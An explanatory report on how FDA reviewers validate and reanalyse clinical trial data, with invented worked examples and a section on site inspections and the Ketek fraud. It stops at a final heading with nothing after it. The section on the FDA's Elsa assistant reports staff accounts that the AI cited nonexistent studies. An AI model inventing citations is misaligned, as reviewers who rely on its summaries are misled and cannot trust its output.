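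- The annotated case report form is a blank copy of the form with the matching SDTM column name beside each field.
- The reviewer's guides, one for SDTM and one for ADaM, are written in ordinary prose. The company uses them to explain oddities, such as a laboratory that changed its method halfway through.
- The programs are the code that built the ADaM tables and produced the main results.

The define file may not match the programs. For example, it might give the censoring date as the last contact with the patient while the code uses the last clinic visit, which could be three months earlier. A reviewer who had only the define file would miss the difference.

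### Checks on arrival

Companies send applications through an electronic gateway, in a standard folder structure called the electronic common technical document. FDA software then applies the technical rejection criteria, a set of fairly basic checks from the agency's conformance guide. For a trial that has to use the standard formats, the software checks for the trial's start date, the demographics table, the main ADaM table of patients, and the define files. The FDA can reject a submission that lacks one of these before any reviewer opens it.

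A much longer set of rules covers the contents. The software flags an adverse event that ended before it began, a lab result with no unit, or a patient who has adverse events but no row in the demographics table. The FDA does not automatically reject a submission because of these findings. Companies run the same rules before they submit, fix what they can, and explain the rest in the reviewer's guide.

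Booz Allen found that submissions can pass the rejection criteria and still lack information that reviewers need. It recommended adding the most heavily used tables to the criteria. Its other figures also suggest that problems were common. The FDA sent 79 percent of its information requests (written questions to the company) within the first 60 days of a review, and about half of these early requests included a question about whether reviewers could use the data. Reviewers said that quality varied even between teams at the same company.

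In Booz Allen's survey, 87 percent of the primary clinical reviewers agreed that standardized data were more fit for use. Approval rates are weaker evidence that the standards helped. In one category, the FDA approved 61 percent of applications with SDTM data in the first round of review and 50 percent of those without, but companies that adopted the standard early may have been better organized.

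More recent figures mostly concern file formats. The FDA's *CBER-CDER Data Standards Program 2025 Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that the agency's drug center received about 430,000 submissions of all kinds in fiscal 2025, 99.5 percent of them electronically. Nearly all applications required to use the standard folder structure did so. These figures do not measure how often a row in a dataset matches the patient's chart.

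### From paper to required formats

For decades companies sent their patient-level data in long printed listings called tabulations, and a large application could fill a truck. To recalculate a result, an FDA statistician had to have the numbers typed in again or ask the company for a computer tape.

In the 1980s some companies began to send the FDA computer-assisted applications. A company typically lent the reviewers a computer loaded with its data and software, or a terminal connected to its mainframe. This made searching easier, but each company built its own system, so reviewers had to learn a new one for each application. They also depended on the company's software to examine its data.

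In the late 1990s the FDA began to accept electronic files in place of paper and chose one file type for datasets. According to Booz Allen, the share of new drug applications and major supplements submitted electronically rose from 7 percent in fiscal 2003 to 99 percent in fiscal 2016.

Electronic files could still have any layout. One company might record sex as M and F and another as 1 and 2, so reviewers had to work out each dataset before using it and could not easily reuse their programs on the next one. CDISC's standards, SDTM from 2004 and ADaM from 2006, addressed this, but companies did not have to use them.

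That ended in stages. The FDA published the first conformance guide in January 2014 and gave companies two years' notice that December, according to Cytel's *New FDA Data Submission Requirements and Substantial Changes* (2024). Standard formats became compulsory for clinical studies that started on or after December 17, 2016. Many companies adopted them earlier. In fiscal 2016, 54 percent of submissions to the FDA's drug center had SDTM data for at least one study. The FDA did not then track how many had ADaM data. Because the rule depends on a study's start date, data from a long trial that began in 2015 could reach the FDA years later in the company's own layout.

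### The formats in 2026

The June edition of the FDA's *Study Data Technical Conformance Guide* (2026) presents the agency's current thinking and does not bind companies. A separate list, the Data Standards Catalog, sets the formats that companies must use.

FDA staff reviewed SDTM 3.0 in 2025, while CDISC was still developing it. Cytel's *SDTM IG 4.0 and SDTM 3.0* describes three proposed tables, including one for event adjudication. That table would give a committee's ruling on patient 042 a standard place beside the site's report, making it easier to find cases where the two disagree.

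Companies must still send datasets in version 5 of the SAS transport format, which dates from the 1980s and is named after a statistics program. It limits each text entry to 200 characters and column names to eight, which is why the tables above have headings like AESTDTC.

The leading candidate to replace it is Dataset-JSON, a CDISC format based on a common way of exchanging data on the web. In 2025, industry volunteers sent the FDA data from five clinical and three animal or laboratory studies. Each package came in three versions: the original SAS files, a Dataset-JSON copy, and SAS files converted back from that copy. The FDA concluded that the new format was not superior to existing processes and that adopting it too early could slow reviewers down. It plans more tests but has set no dates. The test somewhat favored the old format because the data had already been cut to fit SAS files.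 The conversions could reveal losses but were unlikely to show the benefits of longer names and entries.

### Seeing results while the trial runs

The FDA normally gets these datasets after a trial ends. On April 28, 2026, it announced a program to receive some results while a trial is still running. Marty Makary, then the commissioner, said that important signals "can take years to reach the FDA".

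The program began with two cancer trials. AstraZeneca's TRAVERSE is a phase 2 trial in patients with untreated mantle cell lymphoma, at hospitals including MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. Amgen's STREAM-SCLC is a phase 1b trial in a form of small cell lung cancer, and in April the company was still choosing its last sites. The FDA met with each company to set the criteria for reporting a signal. By the time of the announcement, the agency had received and validated signals from AstraZeneca's trial through Paradigm Health (2026), which calls itself the program's sole technology provider.

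In this program, algorithms compare incoming data with the agreed criteria, and only the relevant safety signals and endpoints go to the company and the FDA, according to Becaris Publishing. If patient 042 were in such a trial, the agency might hear of her heart attack soon after it happened, but it would not receive the rows for patients who had nothing to report. It could not calculate a hazard ratio without those rows, because the ratio depends on how long everyone else went without a heart attack. The program may therefore speed up a decision to stop a dangerous dose, but the FDA would still need the full datasets to judge whether the drug works.

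Makary wanted to extend real-time reporting to all phases, which would be harder. In a phase 3 trial, sending endpoints to the company as they occur could undermine the blinding.

The FDA asked for comments on a wider pilot program in early-phase trials. RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* reported that companies and academics wanted clearer objectives, a governance structure and specific measures of success. The Milken Institute (2026) worried that the program might remain limited to the best-funded companies.

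The agency planned to publish its selection criteria in July and choose the participants in August. It is unclear whether it did, and it does not appear to have published a list. In his November 3 roundup, *Washington's Clinical Trial Alphabet Soup*, Schell listed only the program's April steps and wrote that any time savings had yet to be demonstrated. The new acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, has been promoting a separate pilot meant to speed up permission to start testing drugs in people, according to RAPS's *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot*.

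### Where the chain can break

Patient 042's heart attack could be lost from the result at several points. If an ambulance takes her to a hospital outside the trial and she does not mention the heart attack at her next visit, the site has nothing to enter. If she then completes the trial with no other heart attack, her ADaM row has 730 days and a censoring flag of 1, the same as patient 051's.

The coordinator might also copy "chest pain" from the first page of the chart and overlook the discharge letter. The coder would then match that entry to the dictionary term for chest pain, and the committee would never receive the case. In both examples, every column has a permitted value and the dates are in order, so the automatic checks find nothing wrong.

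The company's analysis rules can also remove her heart attack from the analysis. If she had stopped her pills on day 120 and the company counted events for only 30 days after the last pill, her row would show her as censored at 150 days. The FDA can catch this omission because her heart attack is still in the SDTM adverse events table and the define file gives the rule. A reviewer can change the rule and run the analysis again.

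The FDA can check the company's work from SDTM onward, but it has to take much of the earlier work on trust. It asks for the programs that turn SDTM into ADaM, but doesn't routinely ask for those that turn the trial database into SDTM. If a programmer mapped the wrong date field into AESTDTC, the table would look normal, and later calculations would use the wrong dates. To find such an error, or a heart attack missing from the dataset, FDA inspectors have to compare the dataset with the hospital's records.

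One way to reduce these errors is to transfer data directly from the hospital's electronic records instead of retyping it. Much of the information needed for a case report form is already in those records, and the FDA acknowledged in its 2025 assessment that re-entering it by hand raises the risk of mistakes. The agency and the University of California, San Francisco, are testing direct transfer in I-SPY 2.2, a breast cancer trial. Direct transfer might have captured the discharge letter that the coordinator overlooked, but it would not have included a heart attack treated at a hospital outside the system.

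## What FDA reviewers do with the data

An FDA statistician usually starts by trying to reproduce the company's main result, then checks how easily that result changes. No rule fixes the order, but most reanalyses cover the steps below in roughly this sequence.

In an invented trial of a migraine drug, the company enrolls 400 patients at 40 clinics and assigns 200 to the drug and 200 to placebo for 12 weeks. A patient counts as responding if headache days per month fall by at least half. Twenty patients on the drug and four on placebo drop out. Among those who finish, 96 of 180 respond on the drug (53.3 percent) and 80 of 196 on placebo (40.8 percent).

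At the 1999 workshop, the Institute of Medicine reported, Jay Siegel said that reviewers concentrate on the data most likely to affect the decision and look harder when a trial was not blinded. They are also wary of trials meant to show that a new drug is about as good as an old one, because careless measurement tends to make two treatments look alike. That usually hurts a drug being compared with placebo, but it can help one that only has to match an existing drug.

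### Repeating the company's calculation

The reviewer runs the planned analysis on the company's ADaM tables, the datasets prepared for analysis. For the migraine trial this is a comparison of two percentages. The difference, divided by its standard error (a measure of how much it would vary by chance), gives a number called z:

z = (0.533 − 0.408) / √(0.533 × 0.467/180 + 0.408 × 0.592/196) = 2.45

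A z above 1.96 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. Here the p-value is 0.014, so the company's result is significant.

Even this step can fail when a submission is incomplete. In slides from PharmaSUG (2023), a conference for programmers in the drug industry, a speaker listed submissions whose table footnotes cited programs the company had never sent. Other footnotes left out which patients the table covered or which statistical model the company had used. The speaker asked companies to write code that reads only the submitted datasets, because a program that depends on a file on the company's server will not run at the FDA.

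Matching the company's number shows only that its arithmetic is right, so the reviewer rebuilds the result from SDTM, the data as collected. For the migraine trial, the reviewer writes a new program to count headache days from the patients' diaries.

Suppose the FDA's program finds 95 responders on the drug instead of 96. One patient's ADaM row has 12 headache days before treatment and 6 at the end, which meets the 50% reduction required of a responder. The patient's diary has only 11 entries before treatment, and a fall from 11 to 6 is less than 50%. Losing one responder moves the p-value only from 0.014 to 0.019, but the reviewer needs to know whether a rule in the company's program has affected other patients too. The company might answer that one headache ran past midnight and that the analysis plan counts such a headache as two days. In that case the company's count of 96 is correct,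 and the reviewer has to correct the FDA's program.

### Who is in the analysis

Next the reviewer checks that patients were assigned to groups at random and received the treatment they were assigned. The datasets show which treatment the computer assigned, which one the patient received, and when. If the trial measured drug levels in blood, a placebo patient with the drug in her blood suggests a mix-up at the clinic. The reviewer also compares the groups before treatment. Some differences will arise by chance, but a large gap in headache days could mean that clinic staff knew or guessed the next assignment and steered certain patients toward the drug.

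Deciding which patients to exclude takes more judgment. The FDA's old description of its process, *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, gives the example of a medical reviewer who disagrees with the company about which patients the analysis should include. The reviewer may define a new group and test the drug's effect in it. If the result differs from the company's, the reviewer is likely to ask the statistician for a formal reanalysis. The timing of each exclusion matters because a decision made after the company linked patients to their treatments could reflect knowledge of the results.

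Much can depend on which patients are analyzed, as with Duvyzat, which the FDA approved in 2024 for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting disease. According to the FDA's *Drug Trials Snapshots*, the approval rested on an 18-month trial that randomized 118 boys to the drug and 61 to placebo. The main analysis covered only 120 of the 179 boys, those whose thigh-muscle fat fell within a set range on scans taken before treatment. Because the drug cannot affect a scan taken before treatment, excluding boys this way is much less likely to bias the result than dropping those who stopped taking the drug. A reviewer still needs the result for all 179, since the FDA approved Duvyzat for patients aged six and over regardless of their scans.

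The trial was also small. With two boys on the drug for each one on placebo, the main analysis had only about 40 on placebo, so each made up about 2.5 percent of that group. The trial's primary endpoint was the time a boy took to climb four stairs. A boy who can no longer climb them has no time to record, and leaving him out removes one of the worst outcomes from the average.

### Patients with no final result

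The migraine trial has the same problem because the company's analysis leaves out the 24 patients who dropped out. That would be harmless if they were typical patients, but 10 percent of the drug group left, compared with only 2 percent of the placebo group. If the drug had no influence on who left, a gap that wide would occur by chance in only about one in a thousand trials. So the 180 drug patients who finished are a selected group, probably those who tolerated the drug or felt it helping.

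A stricter analysis keeps all 400 patients and counts each dropout as a failure. The response rates become 48 percent and 40 percent, z falls to 1.62, and the result is no longer significant.

Counting everyone who left as a failure may be too harsh, since some of them may have improved. A tipping-point analysis asks how many would have to have improved for the conclusion to change. The reviewer adds responders among the dropouts one at a time and recalculates:

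| Assumption about the dropouts | Drug | Placebo | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 96/180 (53.3%) | 80/196 (40.8%) | 2.45 | 0.014 |
| All failed | 96/200 (48%) | 80/200 (40%) | 1.62 | 0.11 |
| 3 of 20 responded on the drug, none on placebo | 99/200 (49.5%) | 80/200 (40%) | 1.92 | 0.055 |
| 4 of 20 responded on the drug, none on placebo | 100/200 (50%) | 80/200 (40%) | 2.02 | 0.043 |
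| 8 of 20 responded on the drug, all 4 on placebo | 104/200 (52%) | 84/200 (42%) | 2.01 | 0.044 |

If all four placebo dropouts failed, the result is statistically significant again once at least 4 of the 20 drug dropouts responded. If all four placebo dropouts responded, at least 8 of the 20 drug dropouts must have responded for the result to be significant.

The reviewer then has to judge whether 4 responders among the 20 dropouts is believable, which depends on why they left. Migraines often improve without an active drug, as they did for about 41 percent of the placebo patients who finished. A 20 percent response rate is therefore quite plausible if most of the 20 left in the first two weeks because of nausea, but not if they left because their headaches were no better. The reviewer can also look at patients who stopped their pills but kept attending visits. If 9 of 30 such patients on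 the drug responded, the same rate would give 6 responders among the 20 dropouts. If only 2 of the 30 responded, the expected number would be about 1.

Whether the tipping point is relevant also depends on the estimand. If the plan counts quitting the drug as a failure, the dropouts' results are not missing, the trial failed with a p-value of 0.11, and the tipping point cannot change that result. If the plan counts everyone's headaches, even after they quit the drug, the dropouts' results are missing and the tipping point is relevant.

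A sensible reviewer would conclude that the drug may well work but that this trial does not establish it. The apparent benefit is roughly 8 to 12 percentage points, and its statistical significance depends on a few patients whose outcomes are unknown. The FDA would probably want a second trial or other strong evidence. The reviewer would also note that one in ten patients left the trial, which a doctor choosing a migraine drug would want to know regardless of the p-value.

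For outcomes measured on a scale, such as pain, statisticians use a different version of the method. A computer fills in each missing score many times, using data from similar patients who stayed in the trial, so that the final p-value reflects the uncertainty in the guesses. The statisticians then worsen the drug group's filled-in scores in small steps until the result stops being significant. If that takes a penalty of three points when the drug's whole benefit is one point, missing data are unlikely to explain the result. If a quarter of a point is enough, the result is fragile. FDA's *Publications from Office of Biostatistics Staff* lists a 2025 paper on a new tipping-point method, so the agency's statisticians are still refining the technique.

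### When one clinic carries the result

Reviewers also compare clinics with one another and early patients with later ones. They often remove each clinic's data in turn and recalculate the results.

Suppose clinic 12 enrolled 30 of the migraine patients, all of whom finished. In that clinic, 14 of 15 patients responded on the drug and 2 of 15 on placebo. Without the clinic, 82 of 165 patients (49.7 percent) responded on the drug in the company's analysis, and 78 of 181 (43.1 percent) on placebo. The z drops from 2.45 to 1.23, which is not close to significant. Removing 30 typical patients would have lowered it only to about 2.35.

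This does not prove misconduct, because one of the 40 clinics will always have the best result, and removing it will always make the drug look worse. But chance would seldom produce a gap as wide as clinic 12's, so the reviewer would look for other oddities there, such as diaries that all end in the same round numbers or patients who never miss a visit. The reviewer would also ask inspectors to inspect the clinic in person.

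What happens to a bad clinic's data depends on how far the problem extends. At the 1999 workshop, Murray Lumpkin, then a senior official in the FDA's drug center, asked whether the problems are serious enough to cast doubt on the whole study or application and, if they are confined to one site, whether the study holds up without that site's data. The migraine trial would not hold up without the bad clinic's data.

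### Comparing doctors' reports with the committee's rulings

Some endpoints depend on medical judgment. A doctor at a trial site may call an episode a heart attack when another would call it severe angina, which is chest pain without permanent heart damage. An adjudication committee settles such cases by applying one written definition.

The site or the company assembles a file for each suspected event, with test results, scans and the discharge letter, and removes anything that would reveal the treatment. Typically two specialists judge the file separately, and a third person or the full committee settles any disagreement. This is meant to keep judgments consistent, because if the sites apply loose definitions, false heart attacks will turn up in both groups and make a real difference harder to see.

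Adjudication can also introduce bias, so reviewers compare the committee's rulings with the doctors' original reports. In the heart-drug trial, the committee confirmed 40 heart attacks on the drug and 60 on placebo, for a hazard ratio of about 0.65 and a p-value of about 0.04. Suppose the doctors had reported 56 and 66:

| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by doctors at the sites | 56 | 66 |
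| Confirmed by the committee | 40 | 60 |
| Rejected | 16 (29%) | 6 (9%) |

Based on the doctors' reports, the hazard ratio is about 0.84 and the p-value about 0.33, so the result is no longer significant. The committee's decisions account for half of the 20-patient gap between the groups. A committee that did not know which treatment each patient received should reject about the same share of cases in each group, and chance would produce a difference this large in only about 1 in 200 trials.

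A reviewer would then read all 22 rejected files. The committee may have been right to reject them, for example if the drug causes chest pain that resembles a heart attack. But the files might have revealed which treatment patients received, perhaps through a lab value that only the drug changes, or the company might have sent less complete files for some patients than for others.

The committee can judge only the cases it receives, so the reviewer also looks for events that nobody sent it. The reviewer can search the SDTM laboratory table for patients with high troponin but no reported heart attack. This would find a patient whose coordinator had entered only "chest pain". If one group has many more such patients, the problem is more serious than a few clerical errors.

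### Recounting the side effects

The number of side effects depends heavily on how someone groups them.

In the migraine trial, doctors might describe drowsy patients in many ways, and the medical dictionary assigns the reports to different terms:

| Term | Drug (200 patients) | Placebo (200 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Somnolence | 7 | 3 |
| Sedation | 5 | 1 |
| Lethargy | 4 | 1 |
| Fatigue | 6 | 2 |
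| Patients with at least one | 19 (9.5%) | 6 (3%) |

Fewer than 4 percent of patients had each term, so a label that listed only side effects above 5 percent would omit all four, even though nearly one patient in ten had at least one of them. The last row is lower than the sum of the others because some patients had two terms, and reviewers have to count each patient once. The FDA keeps its own lists of related terms, called FDA Medical Queries, so that reviewers group them the same way for every drug.

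The 20 patients who left the drug group had fewer weeks to report side effects, so the percentage of patients with side effects can understate the harm. Dividing the number of side effects by the total weeks of treatment helps, but it can mislead when most side effects come in the first few days.

Companies often combine several trials to find rarer harms, and careless pooling can hide a harm or invent a benefit. In *Statistical Considerations for Premarketing Risk Assessment*, two FDA statisticians, Levin and Soukup (2024), stressed that the analysis has to fit the design of the trials. Here is an invented case in which it does not:

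| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Trial in frail patients | 20 of 200 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Trial in healthier patients | 12 of 600 (2%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |
| Simple total | 32 of 800 (4%) | 24 of 400 (6%) |

The drug makes no difference in either trial, yet in the combined totals it appears to prevent a third of the events. This is because the trial in healthier patients put three people on the drug for each one on placebo, so healthier patients make up a larger share of the drug group than of the placebo group. Comparing the groups within each trial before combining the results removes the error.

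For some harms, a few cases in the individual records matter more than any percentage. Some patients' blood tests show both liver-cell damage and a failure to clear bilirubin, a waste product. When nothing but the drug explains both results, doctors expect at least one in ten of these patients to die or need a liver transplant. Two such cases among 2,000 patients would not be statistically significant, but they could stop an approval.

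### Questions to the company

Throughout the review, FDA staff send the company information requests. For the migraine trial, the statistician might ask when and why each of the 20 patients on the drug left the trial, whether anyone recorded their headaches afterwards, and who approved the midnight rule. The company usually has days or a few weeks to answer, and its reply can include new datasets.

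It is important for reviewers to record which version of the data they used, because otherwise nobody could later tell whether a result came from the original tables or the corrected ones. The cover page of FDA's *Statistical NDA Review Template*, an older form for writing up statistical reviews, has a space for the serial numbers of the documents that the reviewer examined.

The company may not know why a reviewer asked a question. After a 2020 workshop on its review process, the FDA reported that outside participants wanted each request to state its reason, and wanted the published review to record how the company's answer settled the matter. They also pointed out that the FDA documents formal disagreements among its staff, but may not record a reviewer's doubts when no colleague disagrees, such as doubts about a company's explanation for missing data. The newer review format labels tables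 as either the FDA's analysis or the applicant's, which helps readers see what the agency recalculated.

### Software and staff that prepare the data

In 1999, Siegel estimated that reviewers often spent half or more of their time on data validity. That was before standard formats, and the FDA does not appear to have published a newer estimate. The nearest recent evidence comes from the 2020 workshop report. Reviewers had asked for help so that they could spend less time searching through data and formatting documents, which suggests that these tasks still took up a lot of their time.

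FDA specialists do part of this work through services that include JumpStart and KickStart, both covered in Booz Allen's assessment for the agency. In JumpStart, data specialists test a new application's clinical datasets, load them into analysis software, run common safety analyses and take the reviewers through the results. KickStart is a similar service for animal studies. With this help, a reviewer can learn in the first weeks of the review that a table lacks dates, while the company still has time to fix it.

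The FDA also has standard layouts for deaths, serious events, lab changes and other safety results, set out in *Standard Safety Tables and Figures* (2025), a guide from a data team in its drug center. If every application has the same table of patients who quit because of side effects, a reviewer can compare a new migraine drug with the last one. The FDA held a webinar on the tables on June 23, 2026, according to EMWA's *News Summary* (2026), a bulletin for medical writers.

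The layouts save time on common questions, but reviewers still have to think of the unusual ones. No standard table would show that a committee had rejected 29 percent of the heart attacks in one group and 9 percent in the other.

### Elsa

In June 2025 the FDA gave all its staff Elsa, a generative AI assistant that answers questions and writes text and code. The agency released it almost a month early, after a pilot with scientific reviewers. Makary, then the commissioner, said the FDA was using it to speed up protocol reviews and shorten scientific reviews (RAPS, *FDA launches agency-wide AI tool Elsa ahead of schedule*). *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) lists other intended uses, including summarizing side effects, comparing drug labels and picking sites to inspect.

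FDA staff disagreed about Elsa, the agency's AI tool, from the start. In *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025), some said it was accurate and useful, while others said it gave wrong answers. Officials said at a conference later that month that Elsa could not hallucinate, or invent information, when staff used it on a library of documents, RAPS reported.

In July, CNN published accounts from FDA employees that contradicted this. Three said that Elsa cited nonexistent studies, and it could not open many of the documents reviewers needed, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Your Health Today* (2025). "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable," said one employee quoted in The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system*. Jeremy Walsh, the agency's head of AI, acknowledged that Elsa could hallucinate, like similar systems. Makary said that staff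 did not have to use it and that most were using it to find studies and summarize meetings, a smaller role than he had described before, according to NOTUS's *'They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software'*.

These accounts come from a few unnamed employees and describe early versions of Elsa. The FDA has since replaced the underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, with Google's Gemini. The agency does not appear to have published an error rate for any version, so outsiders cannot tell how much Elsa has improved.

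Elsa 4.0, which the FDA launched on May 6, 2026, can analyze numerical data, draw charts and run custom agents that staff set up for particular tasks. The agency also merged more than 40 of its data sources and systems into one platform, HALO, and began connecting it to Elsa so that reviewers would not have to upload each document by hand. The FDA said Elsa does not learn from companies' submissions and that staff verify all of its inputs, analyses and outputs.

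Some of Elsa's work is easier to verify than the rest. If Elsa writes a program to count migraine responders, the reviewer can run it and compare the result with the company's count of 96. Agreement is reassuring only if the program works from the diaries, because a program modeled on the company's code could repeat the company's mistake. A summary of 300 case reports is harder to check. It is meant to save reviewers from reading the reports, but someone has to read them to find out whether Elsa omitted a liver injury.

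Athni warned that errors could now spread through a review, and that reviewers who rely on Elsa may gradually lose the skill to spot them. The FDA adopted Elsa partly to save staff time, but it now has fewer people to check the tool's output. The health department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and began rehiring some the next month, but the agency is still short of staff.

Makary and Walsh have both left. Diamantas, the acting commissioner, says AI remains a top priority, but Tala Fakhouri, an AI and regulatory strategy executive, said it was unclear who now led and governed the agency's AI work (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*).

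## Inspecting trial sites to check that the data are real

The FDA statistician recounted the migraine trial's responders from the diaries as the clinics had reported them. If a doctor at clinic 12 had made up diaries, the recount would still have matched the company's figure. An invented patient's records would include an age, a start date and 12 weeks of headaches, as a real patient's would, and they would pass the automatic checks because the doctor had typed plausible numbers into the usual form.

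A reviewer can search the data for careless fabrication, such as one patient's lab results pasted into another's record. Someone who copies a real diary and changes a few days is much harder to catch, and a doctor who omits a side effect leaves no suspicious entry in the data. To find these problems, an inspector has to go to the clinic and read the charts.

### The inspectors and their powers

The FDA has inspected trial sites since 1977 through its Bioresearch Monitoring program (BIMO). Its inspectors visit investigators, sponsors, contract research organizations, laboratories and the ethics boards that approve trials on people. They check whether the data are reliable and whether the trial protected its participants.

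A doctor who joins a drug trial as an investigator signs a statement promising to follow the protocol and the FDA's regulations. One of those regulations, section 312.68, covers inspection of the doctor's records, as Northwestern University's *FDA Site Inspection Guidance for Investigators and Staff* (2023) explains. Congress spelled out the FDA's inspection powers in more detail in 2022. Sites, sponsors and their contractors must give inspectors access to their paper and electronic records, the computer systems that hold them, and relevant facilities and equipment, according to the FDA's *Processes and Practices Applicable to Bioresearch Monitoring Inspections* (2025). Inspectors can also read audit trails, the logs of who changed an entry and when. They must come at reasonable times and keep trade secrets confidential.

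The FDA has less power over foreign trial sites. If inspectors find violations there, the agency can only refuse to consider the data, according to *The Food and Drug Administration's Oversight of Clinical Trials* (2007), a study by the health department's inspector general. The FDA also gives foreign sites more notice of inspections, because it needs clearance from the country. But inspectors can arrive unannounced, at home or abroad, if a warning might affect what they find.

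During the pandemic, the FDA tried remote checks by video and shared documents. It completed 35 remote checks of clinical investigators in fiscal 2021 and none in fiscal 2024.

### Choosing the sites

The FDA center reviewing the drug picks the sites and sends each assignment to a field inspector, who usually has 30 to 90 days to finish. *Part II*, a chapter of the FDA's instructions to staff, lists what the assignment should contain, including the study protocol, any specific concerns and, where appropriate, a plan for sampling the records. The center generally sends inspectors abroad only when a foreign study supports a marketing application and provides data critical to the decision.

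Several things can bring an inspector to a particular clinic:

- The doctor enrolled an unusually large number of patients.
- Someone complained, or an earlier inspection found problems there or at a similar site.
- The treatment is riskier than most.
- The clinic's results look odd, or the whole trial depends on them, as with clinic 12. European regulators have also explored using patient-level data to choose sites.

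High enrollment matters because a large site has more influence on the trial's result, and because a doctor who enrolls patients far faster than anyone else may be making them up.

### What the inspector compares

The inspector brings the data the company submitted for the site and checks each item against the clinic's own records. University Hospitals' *FDA Inspections Guide* (2025), a handout for the hospital's researchers, lists the main comparisons as primary endpoints, side effects, departures from the protocol and laboratory data. For a migraine patient, the inspector looks for the headache days in the original diary and, if the patient quit the trial, the reason in the doctor's notes.

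The inspector also needs to read the chart for anything missing from the dataset, such as patient 042's heart attack in the heart-drug trial.

Other records help to show whether the trial took place as described. Each patient's consent form should be dated before the first treatment. The clinic should also have received enough pills for the doses it reported. If it reported that 30 patients each took one pill a day for 84 days, it needed 2,520 pills, and a delivery record for only 2,000 would cast doubt on the report.

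Inspectors often read a sample of charts. Suppose a site has 100 patients, 10 of them with false records, and the inspector reads 20 charts at random. The chance of opening at least one false record is about 90 percent. If only two records are false, the chance falls to about 36 percent. Sampling is therefore likely to catch widespread fabrication but can easily miss a single hidden death.

The comparison also fails if the doctor has faked the chart. *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Seife, 2015) describes one researcher accused of fabricating chest X-rays and another who apparently fabricated images of patients' retinas. In such cases, inspectors need to talk to the patients or get records that the doctor did not control, such as an outside laboratory's.

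### Grades, and what happens to the data

At the end of the visit, the inspector discusses the findings with the site and lists any objectionable ones on Form FDA 483. The site does not have to respond, but the FDA will generally consider a response that arrives within 15 business days before taking further action. The center then gives the inspection one of three grades. The counts below come from FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* and cover inspections of clinical investigators.

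| Grade | Meaning | Fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No action indicated | Few or no violations | 484 (79%) |
| Voluntary action indicated | Violations worth recording, but not serious enough for official action | 110 (18%) |
| Official action indicated | Serious violations | 15 (2%) |

Common findings included departures from the protocol, poor patient records, unreported side effects and problems with consent. When an inspection gets the worst grade, the FDA usually sends a warning letter. It can also bar the doctor from research, reject the site's data or refer the case for prosecution.

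The inspector who visited the site only recommends a grade. From fiscal 2000 to 2005, the FDA's drug center changed 133 of 195 recommendations for the worst grade, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General. The drug and device centers moved most of the inspections they reclassified to the middle grade. They often lowered a grade because the center and the agency's lawyers had decided that the violations did not justify a warning letter, or because the site had promised to fix them. The drug center also overturned 145 of 567 clean recommendations because it saw violations that the inspector had not thought significant. A middle grade can therefore mean that the inspector found serious violations and recommended the worst grade.

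The team reviewing the drug decides separately what to do with a site's data. Seife notes that the FDA typically leaves out a site with the worst grade when it judges a drug. The statistician reruns the analysis without that site, as with clinic 12.

Leaving a site out is the right remedy if the doctor invented patients, but it can be a mistake if the doctor hid deaths among patients on the drug, because the new analysis omits those deaths too. A careful reviewer would try to recover the missing events and would also calculate the result assuming that others are still missing.

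### Ketek and Study 3014

Ketek (telithromycin) is an antibiotic from Aventis, now part of Sanofi. In 2001, the FDA refused to approve it and asked for more safety data because of concerns about liver damage and blurred vision. Aventis responded with Study 3014, which compared Ketek with Augmentin, an established antibiotic, in patients with respiratory infections. The contractor PPD ran the study between November 2001 and March 2002.

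The trial was planned for the offices of 1,824 primary care doctors, according to a press account quoted on the blog Health Care Renewal (2006). *Fraud in clinical trials of drugs*, on Sequence Inc.'s blog, reports that more than 24,000 people took part. That is about 13 patients per doctor. Maria Anne Kirkman Campbell enrolled 407, more than anyone else, from a practice that advertised weight-control treatment.

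PPD sent an employee, Ann Marie Cisneros, to look at the site in February 2002. A colleague had already warned her of suspicious activity, and she was alarmed after two days there, according to a statement at a 2008 congressional hearing published by Vote Smart. She later testified that PPD and the drug company both knew of discrepancies and did nothing, Outsourcing-Pharma reported in *'PPD knew about Ketek clinical trial fraud'* (2007).

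When FDA inspectors reached Campbell's office, they immediately called in the agency's criminal investigators. They then visited nine other high-enrollment sites and found serious problems at every one, according to a press report on Health Care Renewal (2007). Campbell pleaded guilty to fraud and was sentenced to nearly five years in prison. In December 2007 the FDA wrote to her at a federal prison camp to offer a hearing, part of the process for barring a doctor from research.

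In March 2004 the FDA's inspection division reported "multiple instances of fraud" in Study 3014, a safety study of the drug Ketek, and warned that nobody could vouch for the data from any of its sites, according to *Grassley slams FDA for citing fraudulent safety study*, from the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley. The agency approved Ketek that spring despite the doubts of a reviewer, David Ross. Officials later said they had not relied on Study 3014 and had looked in it only for findings that would count against the drug, according to Pink Sheet's *Contentious Ketek correspondence*.

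That makes some sense, because invented patients cannot be harmed by a drug. Fabrication in a safety study therefore mostly hides harm, and any harm that still appears is probably real. But for the same reason, the study could not show that Ketek was safe. After reports of liver failure in 2006, the FDA announced that the drug was safe and cited Study 3014 as evidence, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group.

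Rerunning the analysis without Campbell's patients would not have made the study reliable. They were less than 2 percent of the total, so dropping them would hardly have changed the rates of side effects. Inspectors found problems at all ten of the large sites they visited, so the FDA had no good reason to trust the rest of the data.

In 2007 the FDA concluded that Aventis's own audits had documented serious violations by several investigators. It found no evidence that Aventis had either promptly made them comply or dropped them and notified the agency, as Outsourcing-Pharma's *Sanofi slammed by FDA over failure to act on Ketek fraud* (2007) reported.

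### Thirty-five patients in Shanghai

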